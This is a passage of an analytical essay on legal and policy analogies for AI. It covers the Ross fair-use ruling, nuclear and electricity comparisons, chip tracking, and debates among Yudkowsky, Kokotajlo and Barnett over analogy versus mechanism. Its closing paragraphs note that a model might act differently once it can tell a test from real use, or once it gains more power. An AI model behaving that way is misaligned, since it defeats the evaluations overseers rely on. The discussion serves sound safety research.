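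In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc.*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), revised his own 2023 ruling and decided that the copying was not fair use, remarking that "a wise man knows when he is wrong". The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports that the judges called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court thought that Westlaw and ROSS used the headnotes for essentially the same purpose, which was to improve a service that helps lawyers find relevant law. It thought so even though Westlaw shows the headnotes to its customers, while ROSS used them only in training and its customers never saw them. The court described ROSS's use as "minimally transformative, at best".

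Shared function was a sound basis for this part of the decision. Fair use depends partly on whether the copier's product will take customers from the original, and products that do the same job for the same people tend to compete. The court also had direct evidence of competition, since ROSS had marketed its service as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price. But in McBoyle's case, the fact that cars and planes both carry people did not show what Congress had meant by "vehicle."

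The court did not decide how fair use applies to chatbots. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* describes a footnote in which the judges distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool could not produce original expression. The ability to produce such expression may help language model companies show that their copying is transformative, but it would also let their models compete with authors. A company that copies a spy novel to train a model has a different purpose from entertaining a reader, but its customers might use the finished model to write a spy novel. Whether the purposes match therefore depends on whether judges look at the company's reason for copying or at what customers might do with the model.

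The rulings also conflict over licence fees. The Third Circuit counted as a loss the fees Thomson Reuters could have charged for training on its headnotes. Both California judges had rejected this kind of argument as circular, because authors lose a fee only if the company needed a licence, which is what the court is trying to decide. The National Law Review article describes the question as still open for generative models, since ROSS's use was hardly transformative.

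On 2 December 2026, the Third Circuit declined to rehear the case (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). Another California judge, Eumi Lee, is considering whether Anthropic could train its Claude models on song lyrics. The music publishers told her in October that in six months Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests to write lyrics, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the publishers couldn't identify any specific instance of harm to their market. Lee did not rule at the hearing.

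## Comparing AI with nuclear technology and electricity

Judge Alsup's comparison of language models to schoolchildren is one of many that people have used to decide what to do about AI. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and sorted them into five groups by what they describe.

| What the comparison describes | Example | What it draws policymakers' attention to |
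|---|---|---|
| what AI is | a brain | whether ideas from neuroscience apply |
| how it works | "autocomplete on steroids" | bias, and whether the system understands anything |
| how people relate to it | an animal | who is liable for its actions, and whether it needs protection from abuse |
| how people use it | nuclear weapons, electricity | races between states, or effects on industry and inequality |
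| what it causes | pollution | the reliability of information online |

The group about use is the largest, with 15 comparisons. Nine more are about effects, and only nine are about how AI works.

Nuclear weapons and electricity are in the same group, but people draw almost opposite policies from them. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon will want to keep it from most people, while someone who thinks of it as electricity will want everyone to have it. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of how electricity changed military power, objects that much work on AI treats it as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. It compares AI to electricity instead, because both have uses almost everywhere and keep improving. But "AI", like "vehicle", covers so many things that each comparison may suit some of them.

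The choice of comparison can affect which policies people support. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing. People who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health, although most of them still preferred policing.

Maas thinks a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable when the metaphor is only used to describe AI. But when someone uses a comparison to conclude that a policy will work, the conclusion can be false.

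### What the nuclear comparison rests on

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works mention much the same similarities: both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power between states, and could do harm on a global scale. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, says that AI resembles nuclear technology in "consequences rather than physics".

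Having both civilian and military uses is a weak similarity, since lorries and fertiliser have them too. The scale of possible harm is a more informative one. If one accident or attack could kill millions of people, governments have a strong reason to prevent it rather than compensate victims afterwards, whatever the technology. But knowing the scale of the harm isn't enough to work out how to prevent it.

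Hatz found several differences between AI and nuclear technology in these works. AI is software, which people can copy and send anywhere. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. Countries can't easily check what others are doing with AI, and the technology changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb.

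How much these differences matter depends on which part of nuclear history is being compared with AI. Some of the works Hatz reviewed are about the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb, and others are about Cold War strategy, international agencies or the safety of power stations. One proposal from the works on power stations is that AI developers should have to show that certain risks will stay below an agreed level, as nuclear operators do. The fact that people can copy software is a weak objection to this, because the regulator would be dealing with a known company. A stronger objection is that engineers know a lot about how pumps and pipes fail, but developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, so they would find it much harder to show that a risk is low.

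### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world might need a similar body for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many researchers have since considered the idea.

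Some argue that inspections have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so they could help limit dangerous AI. Nuclear inspections depend on inspectors being able to measure what they are looking for and on governments letting them in. Critics doubt that either condition holds for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't tell what a computer is doing by looking at it. A government that doesn't see much danger in AI also has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

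The IAEA also can't force a country to cooperate. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

The critics' contrast with Hiroshima is less convincing. Governments agreed that the bomb was dangerous, but this did not lead quickly to effective controls. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it would have preserved America's lead. It took until 1968 for countries to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most of them not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. So the present disagreement about AI doesn't show that an agency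 is impossible, but even a shared fear of AI might not be enough to create one.

Hatz reports that many researchers have given up on copying any single institution. Some would combine the functions of several, such as the IAEA's inspections and the reviews of evidence by the UN's climate panel. This is sensible because the functions have different requirements. An agency that enforces limits on AI needs to detect secret projects, but one that reviews research on AI risks doesn't. The most developed proposal for detecting such projects is to track AI chips.

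### Chips and uranium

A country that wants to make a bomb from uranium has to mine the ore, process it into a powder called yellowcake and then enrich it. Enrichment raises the share of the rare kind of uranium that can sustain an explosion, and it is slow and expensive. A company that wants to build a leading AI model needs thousands of specialised chips to train it. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds.

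Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could track AI chips somewhat as they track uranium. Controls on nuclear material work because the material has several features, only some of which chips share.

| Why controls on nuclear material work | Is the same true of chips? |
|---|---|
| nobody can build a bomb without the material | mostly, for training the most capable models, though better methods reduce the number of chips needed |
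| few suppliers can provide what is needed to make it | yes |
| inspectors can measure how much a country has | yes, if they can get to the chips and count them |
| radiation helps officials detect it | no, though large data centres are easy to see |
| a stolen design is of little use without the material | no, because a stolen model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train |

Chips are easier to control through their suppliers than uranium is. Each type of equipment that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But when Sastry and colleagues wrote, one company in Taiwan, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

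AI chips are harder to detect than uranium. Uranium can set off a radiation alarm at a port, and inspectors use its radiation to work out what kind it is, but a crate of chips looks like any other computer equipment. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips. Its workers had replaced the labels with those of an invented company. A large group of running chips is easier to detect because it uses so much power. Sastry and colleagues describe a system of 20,000 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it uses about 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes.

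The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. By Gentner's rules for matching, the data would then correspond to the unenriched uranium and the trained model to the enriched uranium. But a trained model can be duplicated by copying a file, whereas a country that has enriched enough uranium for one bomb has to enrich the same amount again for a second.

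Controls on chips can limit who trains a model, but not who has it once the weights are public or stolen. Some companies publish their weights. By contrast, historical cases suggest that a country often needs more than design information to build a nuclear weapon.

The controls can still limit how widely people use a stolen model, because a few dozen chips are enough to run it but not to serve millions of users at once. Sastry and colleagues also suggest that such controls may do more to delay people from getting a dangerous ability than to prevent it. A delay could be valuable if others used it to prepare, for example by fixing weaknesses in their software before more people had a model that could find them.

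Another difference is that nuclear inspectors can distinguish most civilian material from weapons material. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. No similar measure distinguishes a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons, and a single model might do both. A limit on chips therefore restricts both uses.

The chip controls that governments have adopted resemble only part of the nuclear system. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to preserve its own military and technological advantage. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules so that officials could approve sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. These are export controls, like those that nuclear suppliers apply to their equipment. The nuclear system also has IAEA inspectors, who keep accounts of the nuclear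 material that countries already have. The closest counterpart for chips would be an international registry, which Sastry and colleagues list as an option. Export controls need the agreement of only a few supplier countries, but a registry would need the cooperation of the countries that own the chips.

Sastry and colleagues note that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years and say that nuclear controls are probably part of the reason. That seems fair, but radioactivity and the difficulty of building a bomb also helped prevent it, and neither helps with AI.

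### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Hatz accepts most of these differences but doesn't think they make the comparison useless. She argues that nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and new policy options even if AI is not very similar to nuclear technology.

Her main example of a concept is mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries hold back from seeking dominance through AI because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. People can understand and discuss this idea without believing that AI is like a bomb. But if they use it to predict that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, it matters how similar the two situations are. Nuclear deterrence depended on each side being able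 to recognise an attack and retaliate. The AI version depends on countries noticing a rival's project in time, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing.

The warnings also depend on similarities, though not always between the technologies. Researchers draw one lesson from the Baruch Plan, that a country will reject an agreement that makes its rival's lead permanent. This lesson is about how governments behave, so it could apply to AI, ships or satellites. The philosopher Toby Ord drew another warning from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its tight security. Ord concluded that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. This comparison holds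 up well because people can carry ideas out of an AI company as they did out of Los Alamos.

Hatz also counts it as a valuable lesson when researchers find that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is useful to know, but it is what critics of an IAEA for AI have been saying. This part of her defence justifies the critics' work but doesn't support the policy they rejected.

Her argument about new options is the strongest. After the war, officials seriously discussed giving an international body control over the most dangerous nuclear activities, which would normally have seemed naive. People who propose something equally ambitious for AI can point to this as evidence that governments sometimes consider such ideas. They are claiming only that the idea deserves investigation, which requires much less similarity between AI and nuclear technology than claiming that it would succeed.

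Hatz has a good answer to critics who say that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to teach us anything, but not to critics who say that a particular nuclear policy would fail for AI. In many cases she doesn't try to answer the second group. Her different uses of the comparison are also hard to keep apart in practice. Someone who hears that nuclear history offers useful concepts may assume that it also offers a workable treaty. Manheim has a similar worry about comparisons with biological risk.

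### Electricity and slow adoption

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning that it has many uses, can improve a great deal and makes other inventions more valuable. Most lists of these technologies also include steam power and the internet. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worry that such lists now include more technologies than could each have caused a separate revolution. The label describes function very broadly, so we should expect it to support few predictions by itself.

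People most often use the comparison with electricity to predict that AI will change the economy slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI's largest effects will take decades, as electricity's did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with those methods, and adopting the products. Each happens at its own speed. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they consider electricity normal too.

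Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, applies this claim to everything that people call AI, even though the two writers had complained that the word lumps together unlike things. The claim can still cover both chatbots and loan-assessment software because the predicted slowness comes mainly from users, organisations and laws, which the two have in common.

Electricity spread slowly at first. Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, according to David (1990). Factories were slow too, and David and Wright explain why. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the old shafts, with one motor for each group of machines, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange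 the machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and repair one department without stopping the rest.

For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturers' output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital they used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

The delay had several causes. Electricity from power stations didn't become cheap until about 1914 to 1917. Owners were reluctant to replace steam equipment that still worked, and managers had to learn how to organise an electric factory. Other changes in the 1920s helped end the delay. For example, wages rose after mass immigration from Europe ended, which encouraged employers to hire and keep better workers.

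Some of these causes are missing for AI, but others still apply. A company can use a chatbot over the computers and internet connection it already has, without waiting for power lines or scrapping a steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a new AI product can reach its users almost at once, but they argue that people still have to learn what it is good for, firms have to reorganise their work, and governments may have to change laws.

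Electricity didn't always take decades to spread either. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan's transition was more complete than America's by 1930. David and Wright think such countries could move faster because they didn't have to repeat the pioneers' mistakes. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American homes, but that new technologies have generally been spreading faster. The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect some delay between buying AI and reorganising work around it, but much less reason to expect the delay to last as long as electricity's.

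The comparison with electricity could fail because AI systems can already write software and plan work, whereas an electric motor couldn't help its owner redesign the factory. If AI systems become good enough at reorganising a business, they could shorten the stage that most slowed electricity's adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI won't remove limits outside it, such as regulation or people's habits. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

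The blogger oliviahelens makes a different objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Her logic is sound, since a disease can also spread slowly before it spreads fast.

Even someone who says that AI is the new electricity could be predicting either a temporary boost to productivity growth or a lasting one. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most people had one. The dynamo had a longer-lasting effect because people kept inventing new uses for electric power. A third possibility is that AI is more like the microscope, which helped scientists make further discoveries.

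### What firms do with AI

Surveys from 2026 show that many firms have AI but far fewer have reorganised their work around it. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports a study of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of small firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, and MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* covers a survey of small-business workers.

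| Who answered | Use AI | Deeper use or effects |
|---|---|---|
| executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries | 69% of firms | 89% saw no effect on productivity in 2023–2025 |
| 2,473 participants in the Goldman Sachs programme | 86% | 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations |
| workers at American small businesses | 50% | 6% of users automated workflows with little human involvement |

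Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Weighted by employment, about 11% said they had, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. Another survey that September found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work. Both figures could be accurate, since an accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email is using AI at work but may not think of that as producing a service.

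Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between use and integration, and there was a similar gap when factory owners attached electric motors to their old shafts. But it doesn't rule out a much faster change later. The executives were describing AI's effects up to 2025, and the systems have improved a great deal since. Among the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, the share who used it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Those firms aren't typical, since their owners had all chosen to take a business course, but the increase suggests that some firms are moving beyond drafting emails within a couple of years.

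## Whether to replace analogies with reasoning about mechanism

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons and people who compare it with electricity disagree about which older technology to learn from. Another option is to ask how AI works instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued for this in two 2008 essays. His main example was a bad argument for neural networks, the technology that later became the basis of the most capable AI systems.

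### Yudkowsky's argument

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Some enthusiasts expected these networks to become intelligent because, like brains, they have many connected units working at once. Yudkowsky compared this reasoning to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. He wrote that two things that share one property need not share another.

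He also objected that the units in these programs were very unlike real neurons, and that earthworms have neurons too, so neurons alone don't make an animal clever. He suggested that brains might owe their abilities to the long process of selection that shaped them, and that neurons were merely the material evolution had available.

Yudkowsky wanted people to explain a machine without mentioning what it resembles. A computer's designers can show from how its transistors work that it will add correctly. The beads of solder on its circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, but the computer doesn't add because of that resemblance, and it would add correctly even if nobody had ever made an abacus. If it gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, the designers can look for the fault, whereas someone who builds a network because it resembles a brain won't know where to look if it fails to think.

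He suggested asking how shocked a person would have a right to be if a prediction failed. Astronomers could justifiably be shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars, but someone who expected house prices to rise because they hadn't fallen in twenty years would have no right to be shocked if they fell.

Yudkowsky did accept analogies in mathematics, where people can go on to prove what an analogy suggests. He also accepted comparisons between things that the same process produced, such as one year's Christmas shopping and the next. A character in his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* explains that how long many humans sleep is a good guide to how long another human will sleep, but a poorer guide to how long a cat will.

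The economist Robin Hanson thought it was a mistake to choose between analogy and mechanism. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that both are ways of reasoning by abstraction, which means ignoring some details to concentrate on others. An Italian blog post, *Analogie* (2016), reproduces Hanson's example of a hammer. Calculating the energy it delivers requires only its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy involved in the recoil. Whether it is comfortable to hold depends on other details, such as the radius of the handle.

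Hanson is right that nobody considers every detail of a mechanism. But a person has to know something about how hammers work to realise that the head's mass matters and its colour doesn't. So his example is little help to someone who knows only what a new machine looks like.

### What happened to neural networks

Two claims about neural networks are easy to confuse: that their resemblance to brains was a weak reason to expect intelligence from them, and that the networks wouldn't lead to powerful AI unless somebody first understood intelligence.

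The first claim still looks right. Networks in 2008 could handle little more than tasks like reading handwritten digits, although they resembled brains in the ways that had impressed the enthusiasts. Later networks did far better because researchers had improved the designs and could use much more data and computing power. Since the weak and strong networks shared the same general resemblance to brains, no one could have used it to predict which networks would succeed.

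The second claim was false, because engineers built today's systems without a theory of intelligence. They rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, and the network ends up with abilities that nobody designed by hand.

Critics on the forum LessWrong later accepted Yudkowsky's objection to the argument from resemblance, but said he had mispredicted what neural networks would do. They pointed out that he had called himself no fan of neurons and mocked people who still thought a thirty-year-old idea was revolutionary. His defenders replied that he had never said networks couldn't work. He had praised a robot whose builders understood every one of the roughly twenty artificial neurons that controlled it. His main worry was that people can't make a system safe if they don't know how it works.

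That worry is still reasonable, but the critics interpret Yudkowsky's predictions more accurately. In a 2023 interview, he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, had gone further than he had expected the approach to go, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

The enthusiasts' argument was better as a reason to investigate. Brains are networks of connected cells that can think, so it made sense to find out what artificial networks could do. On Norton's theory, the enthusiasts' inference might even have been good, if both kinds of network owe their abilities to some shared fact, such as having a vast number of connections that change with experience.

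It is still uncertain how closely artificial neural networks resemble the brain. Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* reports on MIT research into grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. Other researchers had found similar activity in artificial networks. The MIT team found that very few networks produced it unless their designers made choices that are biologically implausible. In those cases, the designers had partly built in the similarity they observed.

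### Birds and planes

The example of flight seems to support both sides of this dispute. Yudkowsky used it as a warning about analogies, because inventors who copied the flapping of birds' wings failed to fly. The Wright brothers studied birds, but he was fairly confident that birds didn't appear in their final calculations.

Inventors can succeed even when they are wrong about the mechanism. The Montgolfier brothers, whose hot-air balloon carried people in 1783, thought smoke lifted it, when the cause was heat. They could still build a balloon, see whether it rose and try again.

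In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo drew a more hopeful lesson about building intelligence without copying the brain. He imagined people having the same argument about flying machines in the late 1800s and about AI in his own time.

| | Flying machines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| natural example | birds | human brains |
| what sceptics say is missing | flapping, soaring, a bird's control in the air | the brain's way of learning, its ability to recover from damage |
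| what optimists say matters most | the engine's power and weight | the network's size and training time |
| milestone | as much power per kilogram as bird muscle | a network as big as a brain, trained for a human lifetime |

The optimists were right about flight. Before he had any data, Kokotajlo guessed that the key was power-to-weight ratio. His assistant then collected figures for old engines, which showed that people first flew at around the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The data were incomplete, and many of the figures for steam engines used the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the plane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

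Physics explains why power and weight mattered so much. The engine power needed for steady, level flight is

P = Wv/(ηG),

where W is the plane's weight and v its speed, and η (efficiency) and G (glide ratio) mean the same as in the formula for a battery-powered plane's range. The Wrights' plane of 1903 weighed about 3,300 newtons with its pilot and flew at roughly 13.5 metres per second. If η was 0.75 and G was 7, it needed about 8.5 kilowatts. Its engine produced about 9, so one of the same weight with half the power couldn't have kept it in the air.

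No comparable formula gives the size of network needed to run a company. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he didn't explain why size and training time should be the key variables for AI. Bigger networks and longer training have since produced much more capable systems, which supports his choice, but that evidence comes from AI rather than from the comparison with birds.

His other argument depends less on flight. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, with ten times the training, would be enough for powerful AI. Evolution would still have favoured small, complicated brains, because large ones use more energy and make birth harder, and animals with very long childhoods are more likely to die before they breed. Let H be the hypothesis that a simple design would work, and E the fact that brains are complicated. Then

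P(E | H) ≈ P(E | not H),

so E is hardly any evidence against H.

Kokotajlo therefore thinks that people who expect AI to need some property of the brain have to show both that AI can't do without it and that engineers won't soon find a way to provide it. Planes use energy much less efficiently than birds but are still useful. People also learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. Someone could argue that an AI running a company would need to learn as quickly as a person, since its mistakes would be expensive and the world would keep changing. Kokotajlo thinks this is the right kind of argument but doubts some of its premises.

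This is a reply to people who think the brain's complexity proves AI must be difficult. It doesn't show that AI is easy, and Kokotajlo called the history of flight only weak evidence about when powerful AI would arrive. He wanted someone to study more inventions with counterparts in nature. Solar panels would be an encouraging case, because they work differently from leaves and capture more of the energy in sunlight. Dialysis machines would be less encouraging. They clean the blood without copying a kidney, but they don't make the hormones that a kidney makes.

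### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

Many arguments about the dangers of AI compare it with living things. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, lists comparisons with aliens, octopuses and an engineered virus, among others. He thinks these comparisons give people the impression that someone has a specific, credible model of how future AI will behave, when often no one does.

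Barnett also thinks that people choose these comparisons to suit their conclusions. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed an analogy between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a good upbringing can fail, but it doesn't show that AI training is likely to fail.

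One reader answered that the retriever was the more selective choice, because people have domesticated very few species. Barnett replied that breeders select dogs for good behaviour, which is closer to AI training than taking in a wild animal is. By then they were arguing about how strongly training shapes behaviour, and they could have done that without mentioning either animal.

Barnett similarly complained that people criticize analogies selectively. People worried about AI readily reject a comparison with Google Maps because programmers wrote its code by hand, while AI systems learn from data. He wanted them to examine the comparison with chimpanzees just as strictly. In his experience, readers of LessWrong objected much more when he compared AI with domesticated animals than when others compared it with aliens.

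He accepted analogies for explaining an idea or conveying a picture, and as evidence when someone has looked for every relevant case instead of picking a favourite.

### The replies to Barnett

Some readers thought Barnett was asking for the impossible, citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that people can't think without analogies. Even technical terms like "neural network" and "attention" began as comparisons. This may be true, but it doesn't weaken Barnett's case much, because an engineer can call part of a program "attention" without inferring anything about it from human psychology.

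A better reply is that an explicit analogy exposes its assumptions. After criticising other people's comparisons, Barnett described his own expectation that AIs would be "born directly into our society" and shaped to fill human roles. A critic objected that this made readers think of children without saying so, which made the assumption harder to challenge. Barnett answered that he meant the passage to be evocative, and he added a warning that it wasn't an argument. The critic was right about the danger of hidden comparisons, but an assumption is clearest when someone states it directly, as in the claim that AIs trained on human writing will acquire human concepts.

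Others said that people should judge an analogy by the point it makes, much as Byrnes had told Manheim. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and readers accept the comparison even though fields aren't made of string. This reasoning justifies using the chimpanzee analogy as an illustration of what could go wrong, but not as evidence that things probably will go wrong, which is the use Barnett had criticised.

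One reader proposed treating analogies as weaker evidence than either models or reference classes. Under this proposal, people could answer one analogy with another, but should soon ask how each resembles the case in question, and then try to build a model. The reader also thought that the less controversial a reference class is, the better it is.

This rule is sensible for most arguments, but detail alone doesn't justify ranking a model highly. Kahneman's team would have forecast better from the record of similar teams than from its own plan. Agreement is also an imperfect test of a reference class, since everyone may have overlooked the same difference.

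### Barnett's later essay

Barnett developed his case the following year with Erdil and Besiroglu, two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) objected that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relied on parables and made no predictions that anyone could test on existing AI systems. One reader replied that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them before they can observe them.

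The essay's most useful part is about evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that the motives of a trained AI will be similarly hard to predict. Barnett and his colleagues answered that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which don't contain what it learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts all the connections in a network directly. They thought this made gradient descent much more like human learning than natural selection is. Human learning can be predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

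Barnett and colleagues had found a possible critical difference by looking at mechanism, but they then replaced one analogy with another. The new analogy needs the same examination, because children may adopt their community's values partly through social instincts that evolution gave them, and a neural network doesn't inherit those. Their essay also drew support from the history of cars and planes, which people made safer by fixing problems in one version after another. So the essay improves on Barnett's demand for closer reasoning, but it still relies on analogies.

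### When mechanism can replace analogy

Reasoning about mechanism can replace an analogy when someone can derive the projected property from how the target works, and when predictions made in the same way have already proved reliable. They should also be able to explain the result to someone who has never heard of the source. For example, an engineer can calculate how far a plane will glide and explain the answer to someone who has never seen a car or a bird.

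People understand AI well enough to answer some questions by reasoning about its mechanism, without comparing it with a brain. For example, a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it won't fit in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

Engineers can list every multiplication that a model performs, but they can't generally explain how those multiplications produce its choices, so they can't yet calculate whether the model would stay honest if it ran a business. In the journal *Daedalus*, Surya Ganguli (2026) says of AI that "we hardly understand how it works", and calls for physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers to develop a shared science of intelligence.

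Until they do, developers can test the model itself. They still have to infer how it will behave in one setting from how it behaves in another, but the weights are the same in both, so the tested model is a much closer comparison than a chimpanzee or a dog. Tests can still mislead them, especially if the model can distinguish a test from real use. The animal comparisons may help them decide what to test. For example, thinking of the chimpanzee might lead them to check whether a model that behaves well with little power still does so when it has more.
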